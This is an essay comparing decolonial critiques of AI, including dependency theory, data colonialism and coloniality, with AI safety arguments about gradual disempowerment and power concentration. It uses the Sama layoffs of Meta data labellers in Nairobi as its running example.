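# Decolonial critiques of AI and safety arguments about gradual disempowerment: where they agree and differ

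## Two accounts of losing power to AI

Decolonial critics and AI safety writers both warn that artificial intelligence will take power away from people, but for different reasons. Decolonial critics trace AI's harms to the lasting effects of colonial rule on wealth, knowledge and status. They argue that rich countries and their companies take data, labour and minerals from the rest of the world on unequal terms, and that AI extends this colonial pattern. Safety writers study catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI. Some expect gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them there, without any sudden takeover. Others fear power concentration, in which a few people use AI to amass economic, political or military power. The two groups rarely cite each other, although both could use the same layoff as an example.

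Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, describes such a layoff in Nairobi. A woman she calls Grace worked from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. for Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco whose workers trained Meta's AI systems, including the one in its Ray-Ban glasses. Meta's software recorded her productivity and her bathroom breaks. After more than ten years at the firm, she earned 30,000 Kenyan shillings (about $230) a month before tax. On 16 April 2026, Sama announced that she and over a thousand colleagues would lose their jobs because Meta was ending its contract. The firm issued 1,108 redundancy notices, according to allAfrica's *Sama to Cut Over 1,100 Jobs in Nairobi After Meta Contract Ends*.

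A decolonial critic sees extraction in Grace's case, and so do some of the workers. At a meeting of Kenya's Data Labelers Association in early 2026, a speaker named Angela reminded the audience that a British imperial company once ran their country (Koebler, 2026, *'AI Is African Intelligence'*). "We are just products, part of their operation," she said of the people who label data for Meta and its peers. On this reading, the important facts about Grace are her wage, the middleman between her and Meta, and where the profits go.

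A safety writer would focus instead on Meta's announcement in March, a month before the layoffs. Meta said that AI tools built on large language models would do more of the checking of posts against its rules, and that it would rely less on outside vendors (The Star, *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI*, 2026). Workers at outsourcing firms had done much of that checking and had labelled the examples from which such tools learn. Once the tools are good enough, a strike by the labellers does the company little harm. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about workers in general, arguing that human labour and unions lose leverage when an employer can use AI instead. The paper does not discuss Nairobi, so applying its argument to Grace is an inference.

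The case fits the safety reading less well than it first appears to. Grace trained AI systems, whereas Meta's announcement concerned moderators. Grace says workers heard an explanation for the lost contract that was unrelated to automation: a Swedish newspaper had revealed that Meta's glasses were capturing intimate recordings, and Meta emptied the work queues the same night. Outsourcing has not collapsed elsewhere either. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that employment in the Philippine industry was still growing in November 2026. The Nairobi layoffs show how quickly a foreign client can leave, but replacing the workers with AI is, for now, a company's plan.

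Still, the two readings suggest different remedies. Better pay and direct employment would answer the critic's complaint, but both depend on Meta continuing to need workers. If it stopped needing them, Grace would have no bargaining power. The critic can reply that Meta's supply chain did need workers like Grace, and she still earned only $230 a month.

### Where the two literatures come from

The economic half of the decolonial critique began in Latin America after 1945, when economists, many of them at or around the United Nations' regional commission in Santiago, asked why countries that exported raw materials stayed poor. They divided the world economy into a core of countries that control advanced production and finance, and a periphery of countries that supply them on worse terms. The result is dependency, in which the needs of another economy shape a country's development. Researchers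 now use the same vocabulary for AI. *Introduction to the book* (2026), which opens the collection *Digital Labour in a Turbulent Era*, summarises a chapter by Julian Posada in which companies from core hubs such as Silicon Valley use online platforms to appropriate data and labour from the periphery in an unequal exchange.

Decolonial theory added a claim about status and knowledge. Aníbal Quijano, a Peruvian sociologist, used the word coloniality for the hierarchies of race, knowledge and labour that outlast formal colonial rule. Muldoon and Wu (2023) apply his framework to the AI industry in *Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power*. A third strand comes from critical data studies, a field that examines who gains when companies turn daily life into data. The communications scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias use the term data colonialism for the appropriation of human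 life as data for profit. In *Making data colonialism liveable* (2019), they presented it as a new form of an old drive to acquire territory and resources. Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac built on the idea in *Decolonial AI* (2020) and proposed the term algorithmic coloniality for the ways algorithms affect resource allocation and discrimination in societies.

These claims are disputed even on the political left. The historian Quinn Slobodian has argued that Big Tech practises ordinary capitalism, and that colonialism is at most a loose metaphor for it. In *AI's Colonial Reckoning*, Couldry and Mejias (2026) reply that capitalism does order the world, and that its present stage has traceable colonial roots.

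The safety side grew out of research on existential risk. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A famine or war that kills millions is not one if humanity recovers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed such risks in 2002. Most later work on AI concerned two of the faster ones, deliberate misuse and a sudden seizure of control by an AI system with goals of its own. Kulveit and colleagues point out that Bostrom's list also contained a slow one, in which evolutionary development erodes human potential or core values over a long time. Their paper turned a slow loss of this kind into a detailed argument about economies, cultures and states. Others have since taken up the idea. *Human empowerment in an AI society*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many safety writers publish, counts gradual disempowerment among the "central failure modes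 of advanced AI".

### Shared terms

Several words cause trouble because the two literatures use them differently, or because only one of them uses them at all.

The Global South means the poorer or formerly colonised countries of Africa, Latin America and much of Asia. Lechuga López and Lara (2026), in *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, use the term as shorthand for regions with a structural disadvantage in the world economy, which have large populations, low income per head, a lot of informal work and little control over strategic technology. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, prefer "Global Majority", meaning countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania with a history of economic marginalisation and racial classification. Neither term is a synonym for "periphery". Most lists of the Global Majority include China, but Okolo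 and Raji call it a "notable exception" to the concentration of computing power, data and expertise in the West. The categories also hide differences within countries. Lechuga López and Lara expect well-connected elites in the Global South to stay in an AI-driven world economy while their poorest compatriots drop out of it.

Alignment originally meant whether an AI system does what people want. Kulveit and colleagues extend the term to institutions, calling an economy or a state aligned to the degree that it satisfies what humans want. They describe present-day institutions as "fairly aligned", and their argument depends heavily on that description because they are arguing about the loss of something people now have. In a footnote, they add that they do not mean to judge whether these institutions are ethical or just. A decolonial critic could accept the definition and still ask which humans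 an economy satisfies, since it may not satisfy a consumer in Toronto and a data labeller in Nairobi equally.

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models now succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. Another test is more relevant to outsourcing workers. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic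 reported a result of 41.3% on the same test.

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models. The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest models that the public can use. These companies need vast amounts of compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI, and according to Okolo and Raji, almost half of the world's data centres are in the United States. Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The best are Chinese and are some months behind the leading American models. A government in Nairobi or Manila can therefore run one of these models without an American company's permission if it can get the compute, but building the next strong model is much harder.

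### How little the two sides cite each other

*Gradual Disempowerment* is about people losing power to economic systems, but neither its discussion of related work in economics, history and sociology nor its reference list names a dependency theorist or a writer on data colonialism. That discussion covers military competition between states, corporate capitalism, automation and wages, and cultural drift. Several of the paper's examples come close to decolonial concerns. It uses rentier states, which live on rents such as oil revenue rather than taxes on their citizens, to show what happens when a government can do without its people. It uses a cup of coffee to explain how well markets serve consumers, and concedes in a footnote that the coffee supply chain has problems. It also points to Indigenous peoples in North America to illustrate how human culture might flourish and lose influence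 at the same time. Coffee and Indigenous dispossession are standard subjects in the decolonial literature, but the paper uses them to illustrate a future that awaits everyone.

Lechuga López and Lara come closer than anyone else to the safety argument from the side of the Global South. In their worst case, a world economry run by AI no longer needs poor countries' labour or markets, and their people pass "from exploitation to irrelevance". This is very nearly gradual disempowerment, but it specifies where people lose power. Yet they, in turn, cite neither the earlier paper by Kulveit and colleagues, *Gradual Disempowerment*, nor Couldry and Mejias. Both *Gradual Disempowerment* and their own paper draw on Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's economic scenarios for the arrival of human-level AI. Lara also works at Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, with which David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual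 Disempowerment*, is affiliated.

Decolonial critics mostly discuss existential risk in order to object to it. An essay in the AI Lexicon series of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, cites Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord as examples of a discourse centred on the Global North, and points to extraction from the South that may already be under way. Zhang and Lu similarly criticise alignment research, arguing that the preferences engineers collect are not neutral inputs because colonial inequalities have shaped them. Critics also commonly question motives. According to Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, the loudest prophets of superintelligence are the people building it. That description fits several chief executives, but it fits Kulveit and colleagues poorly, since their listed affiliations include universities, nonprofit groups and a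 British public research agency, but no frontier developer.

There are more exceptions than the reference list of *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) discuss human extinction, alignment, unequal exchange and "algorithmic colonialism" together. They are ecological economists who criticise the pursuit of growth, and they argue that AI built in an economy aimed at endless growth will inherit that goal. However, they give the colonial material only one paragraph and do not test one account against the other. Some African researchers also use the safety field's own vocabulary. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) includes existential risks in its definition of AI safety, and Cecil Abungu, an affiliate of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, is the lead author of *Why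 Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*.

Among writing from the safety side, *AI enabled coups will happen first in developing countries*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes closest to connecting the two accounts. It links gradual disempowerment to power concentration and argues that countries which use frontier AI without producing it will suffer both first, because the legal protections that bind a developer at home do not extend to them. Its historical precedent is the United Fruit Company in Guatemala, an example any dependency theorist would recognise, though the post cites no dependency theorists.

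Few works compare the two literatures directly. When their claims seem to agree or conflict, this is usually an inference from reading them together rather than a reported finding.

### Where they part

The two accounts disagree most deeply about whether being needed protects people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states and markets have served people largely because they needed people's work, taxes and military service. Colonial economies also depended on people's work, but served those people very badly. This suggests that dependence protects people only under certain conditions, which the safety argument would need to specify.

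The two accounts also differ on the more empirical question of what is happening to poorer countries now. Decolonial critics say these countries are being exploited, which requires workers. The safety argument is that companies will stop needing workers. Lechuga López and Lara suggest that informal workers may lose access to credit, insurance and contracts before any machine can do their jobs, because AI systems allocate these things to people with verifiable records.

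The two sides also weigh losses differently. People worried about existential catastrophe consider a permanent loss for all of humanity the worst outcome, which can make present injustice look like a smaller problem. Critics object that some peoples have already permanently lost land, languages and self-government, and ask why such losses should cause alarm only when they threaten everyone.

Finally, the two accounts disagree about who is dangerous. Couldry and Mejias describe a drive to seize assets for the benefit of "extractive elites", a group that people can oppose. Writers on power concentration also look for someone responsible, who could just as easily be a general or a foreign government as a company. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence without anyone setting out to take it, because each firm and state follows its own incentives.

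## Dependency theory and what it says about AI

Dependency theory grew out of a dispute about the price of raw materials. In May 1950, two economists at the United Nations, Raúl Prebisch and Hans Singer, each published work in English arguing that raw materials lose value over the long run relative to manufactured goods. Economists now call this the Prebisch-Singer thesis (Toye and Toye, 2003, *The Origins and Interpretation of the Prebisch-Singer Thesis*). A country's terms of trade are the amount of imports it can buy with a given quantity of exports. If the thesis is right, the terms of trade worsen over the decades for a country that sells coffee and buys machines.

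Using British trade prices, Prebisch (1950), in *The Economic Development of Latin America and its principal problems*, calculated that buying the same manufactures took 58.6% more raw materials in the 1930s than in the 1860s. If the quantity of manufactures that a fixed amount of raw materials could buy is set at 100 for 1876–80, it had dropped to about 86 just before the First World War and to 64 by 1936–38. The standard theory of trade implied the reverse. Industry was becoming more productive faster than farming and mining were, so machines should have become cheaper relative to coffee, and coffee growers would have shared in industrial progress without building factories.

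For example, suppose a bag of coffee sells for $200 and a tractor costs $20,000, so a country must export 100 bags for each tractor. Some years later, coffee sells for $180 a bag and a tractor costs $27,000. The country must now export 150 bags for each tractor, so its terms of trade have fallen by a third. If the growers have meanwhile learned to produce 150 bags with the labour that used to yield 100, they can still buy only as many tractors as before, and the whole benefit of their improvement has gone abroad.

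Prebisch explained the shift by how wages change over the business cycle. In a boom, companies in the industrial countries compete for workers, unions press their demands, and pay goes up. In the slump, those workers resist pay cuts, so the pressure to reduce costs moves to the countries that supply raw materials, where workers are poorly organised. Raw material prices rise faster than industrial prices in the boom but fall further in the slump, and the gap between them widens with each cycle.

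He gave an example in which productivity rises by 20% in farming and 60% in industry. If prices fall in step with costs, farmers and industrial producers can each buy 40% more finished goods with their output. If industrial incomes instead rise by 80% and farm incomes by 20%, farmers can buy only 12% more and industrial producers 68% more.

His remedy was for Latin America to build industry while continuing to trade. The region needed export earnings to pay for machinery, and he warned against setting up factories just because they replaced an import. Samir Amin's later proposal of delinking, under which a country subordinates its foreign trade to its own development needs, went much further.

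### From a bad bargain to dependence

Andre Gunder Frank, an economist who had moved from the United States to Chile, made a much stronger claim in *The Development of Underdevelopment* (1966). He argued that a country became underdeveloped when it joined the world economy as a satellite of a richer one. Rich countries had once been undeveloped, he wrote, but never underdeveloped, so he rejected the idea that poor countries were at an early stage of the same process. Frank concluded that poor countries could now develop only by breaking most of their ties to richer ones.

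Brazil was Frank's clearest case. The Northeast, the interior of Minas Gerais and the North each had a golden age as an export region. When the market or the region's productivity declined, foreign and Brazilian investors lost interest and left the region poor. Frank blamed the earlier integration into the export economy, which had created growth that could not sustain itself. The abandonment of these regions resembles what safety writers worry could happen to people the economy no longer needs, though this comparison is an inference.

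Frank also predicted that São Paulo's new industry would stay limited because foreign capital was taking it over. Brazil then grew by roughly 10% a year between 1968 and 1973, with foreign manufacturers playing a leading role. This growth is hard to reconcile with a theory in which dependent countries cannot grow.

*The Structure of Dependence* (1970), by the Brazilian economist Theotonio dos Santos, defines a country as dependent when the growth of another economy conditions its own. The dominant economy can expand on its own, whereas the dependent one expands only as a reflection of that growth, which may help or harm it. A dependent country can therefore have good years. Dos Santos also noticed that the machines poor countries needed for their factories were patented, and that the foreign companies that owned the patents often preferred to collect royalties or set up their own local plants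 rather than sell the machines outright.

Fernando Henrique Cardoso, a sociologist who later became Brazil's president, and Enzo Faletto, a Chilean historian, asked who inside a country gains from such arrangements. In *Dependency and Development in Latin America* (1969), they argued that foreign companies cannot run a country's economy from outside and need local allies, such as exporters, industrialists and officials, who share their interests. When the growth of protected home industries ran into crisis, most governments opened their markets to foreign capital, and a new alliance formed around it. A country could then industrialise while remaining dependent, with much of the gain going to the alliance's members.

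This argument can apply to AI even when a country's economy is growing and no foreign actor intends harm. A Kenyan outsourcing manager, a minister who wants a data centre and an American developer could all benefit from a deal that leaves the country with little control over the technology.

### Data and labour as the new exports

The coffee example also applies to AI, with an hour of data labelling in place of the bag of coffee and a month's subscription to an AI service in place of the tractor. Timcke, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, puts a data annotator's pay at about $2 an hour. At that rate, a $20 subscription would take ten hours of labelling to pay for. If pay then fell to $1.60 an hour and the subscription rose to $24, it would take fifteen.

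The terms of trade are harder to calculate for data because it often has no price. A user in Lagos who lets an app record her location gets a free service in return, and a hospital that shares scans with a foreign software firm may get a discount. To calculate the terms of these exchanges, someone must first decide what the data is worth. Critics may well be right that the exchanges are unequal, but they cannot demonstrate it with a price index.

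Most recent writers accept the analogy anyway. *A Comprehensive and Critical Literature Review of Dependency Theory* (2025), which covers 183 sources, describes peripheral countries as supplying raw data and cheap digital labour in return for access to software and infrastructure that the core controls. Its "digital core" is mainly the United States and China. Almarzouq, in *Rethinking Open Science Through Dependency Theory*, extends the complaint to data that scientists share freely. She argues that Northern AI companies can use this data too, often without paying the communities it came from fairly or giving them any say.

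Timcke, a researcher at the University of Johannesburg, applies the same logic to hardware. Factories in countries such as Vietnam, Malaysia and the Philippines make equipment, while the profits go to companies in core countries that own the designs and control access to customers. Many of these companies route their revenue through tax havens. He treats a trained model as a kind of machine that is expensive to build but that its owner can keep renting to new customers at little extra cost.

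Cloud services resemble the patented machinery that worried dos Santos. A bank in Nairobi that uses an American model through the cloud pays for each use but never owns the model, and the developer can raise the price or withdraw the service. Dos Santos was writing about factories, so the parallel is an inference, but the bank would depend on the developer even if the price were fair.

Okolo and Raji describe another harm that prices don't reflect. Countries that import AI often get systems built from Western data for Western conditions, and these systems may work badly elsewhere. Building better ones at home is difficult when skilled people leave, and they cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI researchers move abroad. *Artificial Intelligence and the Reconfiguration of Global Inequality* adds environmental damage to the harms that northern technology firms push onto the South. But in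 *Introduction*, the opening editorial of a journal issue on AI in South America, Vivares, Albornoz and Martens (2026) point to resistance and new claims to sovereignty alongside technological dependency.

Investment figures show how few places have a large stake in the companies that build AI. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), private investors put $344.7 billion into AI companies in 2025. American companies received $285.9 billion of it, or 83%. Chinese companies received $12.4 billion and Indian companies $4.1 billion. No African or Latin American country was among the top fifteen, and all the countries outside the top fifteen shared less than $9 billion between them. In generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code, the American share was about 96%. (Timcke mistakes the American total for generative AI, $163.6 billion, for the world total, and so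 understates his own case.)

The figures leave out state money. Stanford HAI reports an estimate that Chinese government funds invested $184 billion in AI firms between 2000 and 2023. The figures also fit poorly with a division between North and South. India attracted more private AI investment than Germany, and Singapore attracted more than Japan. The big gap is between the United States and everyone else. A German company that rents an American model has a milder version of the Kenyan bank's problem, though German industry was never part of the periphery.

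### How well the theory has held up

Prebisch admitted that his price table ignored improvements in the quality of manufactures, so a 1930s machine counted as the same good as a much worse one from the 1870s. Critics also objected to his use of British prices. British import prices included shipping costs, which fell sharply in the late nineteenth century. Part of the fall in what Britain paid for raw materials therefore came from cheaper freight, which did not hurt the growers.

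Later economists had better data. *The Prebisch-Singer Hypothesis* (Harvey, Kellard and colleagues, 2010) tracked the prices of 25 commodities relative to manufactures, with some series going back to 1650. Eleven showed a significant downward trend over all or part of the period, and none of the other fourteen showed a significant upward one. So Prebisch was right about many commodities, but the decline he described is not a law that covers everything a poor country might sell. Changes in the quality of manufactures also remain a problem for any index that compares them across centuries.

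Another objection is that Australia and Norway export raw materials and are rich. This weakens the price thesis more than it weakens Prebisch's explanation of it. He thought exporters lost out because their workers lacked the bargaining power to keep their gains, and that explanation doesn't depend on what the workers produce. It also applies to data labelling, where workers like those in Nairobi bear the loss when a client leaves.

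The most quoted numbers in this literature concern unequal exchange, a broader claim than the one about falling commodity prices. *Raul Prebisch and the Origins of the Doctrine of Unequal Exchange* reports that Arghiri Emmanuel, Frank, Amin and others adopted Prebisch's terms and modified them extensively. Emmanuel's version starts from the fact that workers cannot move freely to where wages are high. Goods from low-wage countries therefore sell cheaply even when their makers are just as productive, and an ordinary sale at market prices transfers value to the richer partner. Prebisch had made a related point in 1950, that free migration would have pulled American wages down towards those of the rest of the world.

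In *Plunder in the Post-Colonial Era*, Hickel, Sullivan and Zoomkawala (2021) tried to measure the transfer. They in effect revalued the South's exports at the North's general price level and counted the difference as a loss. If prices in a country are half as high as in the North, a dollar of its exports counts as two dollars' worth of goods, so the country loses a dollar. They estimated a loss of $2.2 trillion in the latest year they studied. Almarzouq quotes that figure, together with a total of $152 trillion over about sixty years that includes the growth the South might otherwise have had. She attributes the annual loss partly to debt repayments and profits sent abroad, but the calculation only revalues exports and includes neither.

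The method's obvious weakness is that it relies on general price levels, which are a poor guide to what exports would fetch. Prices are low in poor countries largely because of things that aren't traded across borders, such as haircuts and rent. Buyers would also purchase less at twice the price. Hickel and other colleagues partly answer these objections in *Imperialist appropriation in the world economy* (2022) by counting physical quantities. They estimate that in 2015 the North used 188 million more person-years of Southern labour, embodied in traded goods, than it supplied in return. This is strong evidence that the North depends on Southern work. Calling it a theft of equal value requires the further premise that an hour of labour is worth the same everywhere, which most trade economists deny. The $2.2 trillion is best read as a measure of the gap in wages and prices, not as a sum that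 fairer contracts could recover.

South Korea and Taiwan are the standard counterexamples to dependency theory. Both were poor, mostly agricultural former colonies of Japan in the 1950s, and both became rich by selling manufactured goods to the core. This seems to refute Frank's claim that countries could develop only without such ties. Defenders of the theory reply that the Cold War gave both countries unusual help, including American aid and easy access to the American market. They add that both governments redistributed land, and that the South Korean government also restricted foreign ownership and steered cheap credit to companies that met export targets.

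Prebisch could claim both countries as successes, since they industrialised while trading heavily. But if dependence explains every failure and special circumstances explain every success, no country's history could count against dependency as a general theory. Dependency theorists can still make a narrower claim, that a poor country can develop through trade if it has a capable government and the core countries allow it.

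Timcke asks whether the core would still allow the periphery to catch up. AI requires far more capital than textiles or shipbuilding did, and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips on security grounds. He suspects that these two obstacles together may rule out the catch-up strategies of the late twentieth century. The cost of data centres supports his suspicion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front price of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, nine times the private AI investment that India attracted in 2025.

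Taiwan is hard to fit into dependency theory. Dependency theorists would once have placed it in the periphery, but it now holds one of the strongest positions in the AI industry. Its factories make most of the world's most advanced AI chips, and American developers depend on them. However, Taiwan took decades to reach this position, and it started before anyone thought of AI chips as a matter of national security.

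### Falling AI prices

Falling prices are the biggest problem for the AI version of the theory. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests has been falling about 13-fold a year. They calculate that in January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, a newer OpenAI model scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

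An hour's pay for the annotator on $2 an hour therefore first bought about seven answers and later 5,000, so her terms of trade improved roughly 700-fold. They would have improved about 350-fold even if her employer had halved her pay. Estimates vary with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work that found prices falling 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.23-fold on another. Even at the slower rate, annotators' pay would have to drop by more than two thirds every year for the terms-of-trade argument to hold.

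Prebisch expected companies and workers in the core to keep the gains from higher productivity, but AI developers have had to pass much of their gains on to customers because rivals catch up quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, and concludes that a fixed level of capability gives a company little lasting advantage. This pattern is much closer to the textbook account of trade, which Prebisch attacked, than to his own account.

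A defender of the theory can reply that the profits have moved to the newest models. Roodman and Bye provide some support for this. They find that the cost of a given capability falls by 66% a quarter when it is new but by only 32% a quarter two years later, and they suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium before competitors arrive. The two kinds of price index are also not directly comparable, because Epoch AI holds quality fixed and Prebisch's table did not. A software firm in Nairobi that competes with American firms using this year's model gains little from being able to buy last year's model for a thirteenth of the price, and the amount it must spend on AI to keep up may not be falling at all.

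The profits may also be in compute. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, demand for AI chips continues to exceed supply, and Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. The price of each answer can fall sharply while the owners of scarce chips and data centres earn more than ever. It is less certain that developers profit. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic took in about $14 million in revenue per employee, but Timcke stresses that AI companies have run persistent losses. Where a developer sells below cost, its investors are subsidising its customers, including those in Kenya. The reply is therefore convincing for compute as long as the shortage lasts, but speculative for the models.

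Dos Santos's definition offers a better defence because it does not depend on prices. A country that gets excellent AI for almost nothing may still be unable to build it, repair it or do without it. Cheap imports have also harmed local producers before. In the nineteenth century, machine-made British cloth became cheaper, which helped Indian buyers but ruined many Indian weavers. However, dependence in this sense cannot support the claim that AI makes the periphery poorer, because a consumer who depends on a cheap and useful import may still be better off.

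Labour exporters face a further difficulty that coffee growers did not. The tractors that coffee growers imported could not replace coffee, but an AI model can do some of the labelling, content moderation and customer support that Kenya and the Philippines sell. As AI gets cheaper, it lowers the price of the labour it competes with, though the terms of trade may still look very good for the workers who keep their jobs. Frank expected something similar in Brazil in 1966, when he wrote that a synthetic coffee substitute promised to deal the coffee economy "a mortal blow". The substitute never displaced coffee, and Brazil is still the world's largest producer. AI has already got further as a substitute for labour, judging by the freelance projects that agents now complete in the Remote Labor Index.

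## Data colonialism and decolonial critiques of AI

Dependency theory deals with prices, so it explains little about data that people hand over for free. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias built their theory around that kind of exchange and first presented it in *Data colonialism* (2018). They regard the taking of data as a new stage of colonialism, not just something that resembles it.

Couldry and Mejias start from an analysis of historical colonialism, which *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (Mollema, 2024) summarises. In this analysis, colonial powers took resources, set up unequal social relations that kept the resources coming, kept most of the proceeds, and spread ideologies such as racism that made all this look justified. Couldry and Mejias look for the same pattern in the data economy.

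### How everyday life becomes a resource

When a woman walks to a clinic with a phone in her pocket, the phone may log her route, a company may combine the route with her search history, and advertisers may pay for a guess about her health. Her walk has no commercial value until someone turns it into data. In *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* (2021), Couldry and Mejias restrict the term "data colonialism" to data made for profit, so it doesn't cover a clinic that scans its own paper files.

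The company then treats the data as if nobody owned it. European colonisers used the doctrine of terra nullius, or land without an owner, to claim places where people already lived. Couldry and Mejias cite the legal scholar Julie Cohen, who argues that companies and governments regard data in the same way, as "just there" for them to take.

Couldry and Mejias compare the terms of service that people accept with a click to a Spanish colonial document called the Requerimiento. From 1513, conquistadors had to read it out before they attacked a community in the Americas. It told the listeners that they could submit to the crown and the Church or face war and enslavement, and that any deaths would be their own fault. The listeners did not understand Spanish, but the reading created a record that Spain had offered them a choice. With terms of service, the company writes the text, few users could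 follow it even if they tried, and the click protects the company legally by recording their consent.

The comparison is more accurate about how such a document works than about what happens to someone who refuses it. A person who rejects an app's terms loses access to the app. That is serious for a driver who gets all her work through it, but far less severe than having her village burned down.

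Finally, a story about progress makes the taking look like a service. Couldry and Mejías (2026), in *Colonialismo de datos*, describe how the advisers of Lobengula, king of the northern Ndebele in what is now Zimbabwe, distrusted the telegraph wires that Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company was putting up in the late nineteenth century. They suspected that the white men meant to tie up their king with the wires. The company went to war with the Ndebele in 1893, citing the theft of copper wire as one pretext, and the telegraph helped it organise the colonisation that followed. By 1930, European settlers made up 5% of the population and held about half the land. Yet people often tell stories like the one about the advisers to mock those who fear technology.

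In *AI as knowledge capture and colonial landgrab*, Couldry (2023) extended the theory to AI, which he described as treating everything people communicate as its data territory. The Requerimiento analogy fits this case less well, because most people whose writing trained a language model never accepted any terms from its developer. The developer therefore has to defend taking their writing under copyright law and can't rely on their having agreed to it.

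Chinmayi Arun, a legal scholar at Yale, admires the theory but thinks the image of extraction is misleading. In *‘Data Colonialism’ and the Political Economy of Big Tech*, Arun (2025) writes that data has no raw form because somebody has to choose the categories that a dataset sorts people into, and that choice can itself do harm. She compares the harm to rebuilding a seafaring community's town without piers. She also finds Couldry and Mejias too hopeful about the law, since contract and trade-secret rules let companies keep exclusive control of what they collect. That criticism is a little unfair to their earlier work, since they had already argued in 2019 that the system needs new regulation to make its injustices "liveable".

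Another weakness of the comparison with land is that a farmer who loses a field can no longer plant it, whereas the woman with the phone still knows where she walked. She has lost control over what strangers know about her, and she gets no share of what they earn from it. These losses are real, but the history of land seizure is no guide to their size.

### Coloniality of power

Couldry and Mejias take their account of knowledge from Aníbal Quijano, who worked in the late 1960s at the UN commission in Santiago where much of dependency theory took shape. His later work stressed the racial division of labour, which an account of trade leaves out. Colonial rulers in the Americas had sorted hundreds of peoples into a few races and assigned each race a kind of work. Indigenous people owed tribute and forced labour, enslaved Africans worked the plantations, and wages and public office went mostly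 to Europeans. This sorting continued after the colonies won independence from Spain.

Quijano called this the coloniality of power. As *Decolonial AI* explains, he thought it controlled authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge, including people's sense of who they are. Writers on AI most often use his claim about knowledge. He argued that Europeans had passed off their own view of the world as universal reason, which made everyone else's knowledge look like superstition. Couldry and Mejias see the same presumption in the idea that companies can understand and govern the world properly only by collecting as much data about it as possible.

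Dependency theory compares countries using evidence about trade, investment and ownership. Coloniality is a ranking of people, which can divide a single country and persist after that country becomes rich. South Korea's growth is hard for dependency theory to explain, but it does not contradict Quijano's claim, because a country can become rich while its universities still rank a paper in English above one in Korean.

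An American case from *Decolonial AI* also shows the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that a widely used algorithm was passing over Black patients who needed extra medical care. It used past spending on a patient as its measure of need, and American hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones. Dependency theory doesn't explain this, since everything happened inside the core. Quijano's theory at least explains why the spending differed, but the researchers didn't need it to remove most of the bias. They did that by having the algorithm predict illness as well as cost.

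Coloniality can survive both independence and wealth, so it is hard to say what a society without it would look like. The concept is most useful when a writer can trace a specific colonial practice to the present.

### Testing grounds, imported software and infrastructure

Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac tried to do this for particular AI systems. Mohamed and Isaac then worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They and Png distinguish algorithmic oppression, in which automated decisions keep one social group below another, from exploitation, in which companies take unfair advantage of people who are already badly off. They add dispossession, in which rules about technology move power and assets from the many to a few.

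The most original example in *Decolonial AI* is beta-testing, the trial of unfinished software on real users. Britain tried out new medical practices in its colonies, and companies now test systems in countries whose laws would not stop them. The paper cites Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that worked on Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, partly because data protection was weaker there, and that intended to use its tools in American and British elections afterwards. The dates fit Nigeria but not Kenya, which voted in August 2017, after both the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's election, so the Kenyan campaign can't have been a test for either. Legal protection was still weaker in both countries. Mohamed, Png and Isaac also find this kind of testing within rich countries, for example in New Orleans, where the data company Palantir tried out predictive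 policing without public approval.

The paper also criticizes early AI safety work. The Asilomar principles, guidelines that AI researchers drew up in 2017, dealt with autonomous weapons and the safety of human-level AI. Mohamed, Png and Isaac consider both important, but object that the guidelines overlooked the conflict zones in developing countries where people would feel the risks to peace and security first. They object to whom the safety argument leaves out, but do not dispute the argument itself.

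Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist from Ethiopia, argues in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) that corporate profit drives the new colonialism, whereas governments drove the old one, though she adds that the line between them is fuzzy. In 2016, Facebook announced that it was mapping the population of most of Africa from satellite images. It spoke of humanitarian aid and of "connecting the unconnected", which Birhane likened to the old colonial assurance that outsiders knew what Africans needed. Facebook later released its maps free of charge, and aid agencies have used them. Her objection still applies, because it concerns who gave Facebook the authority to produce official-looking knowledge about a continent.

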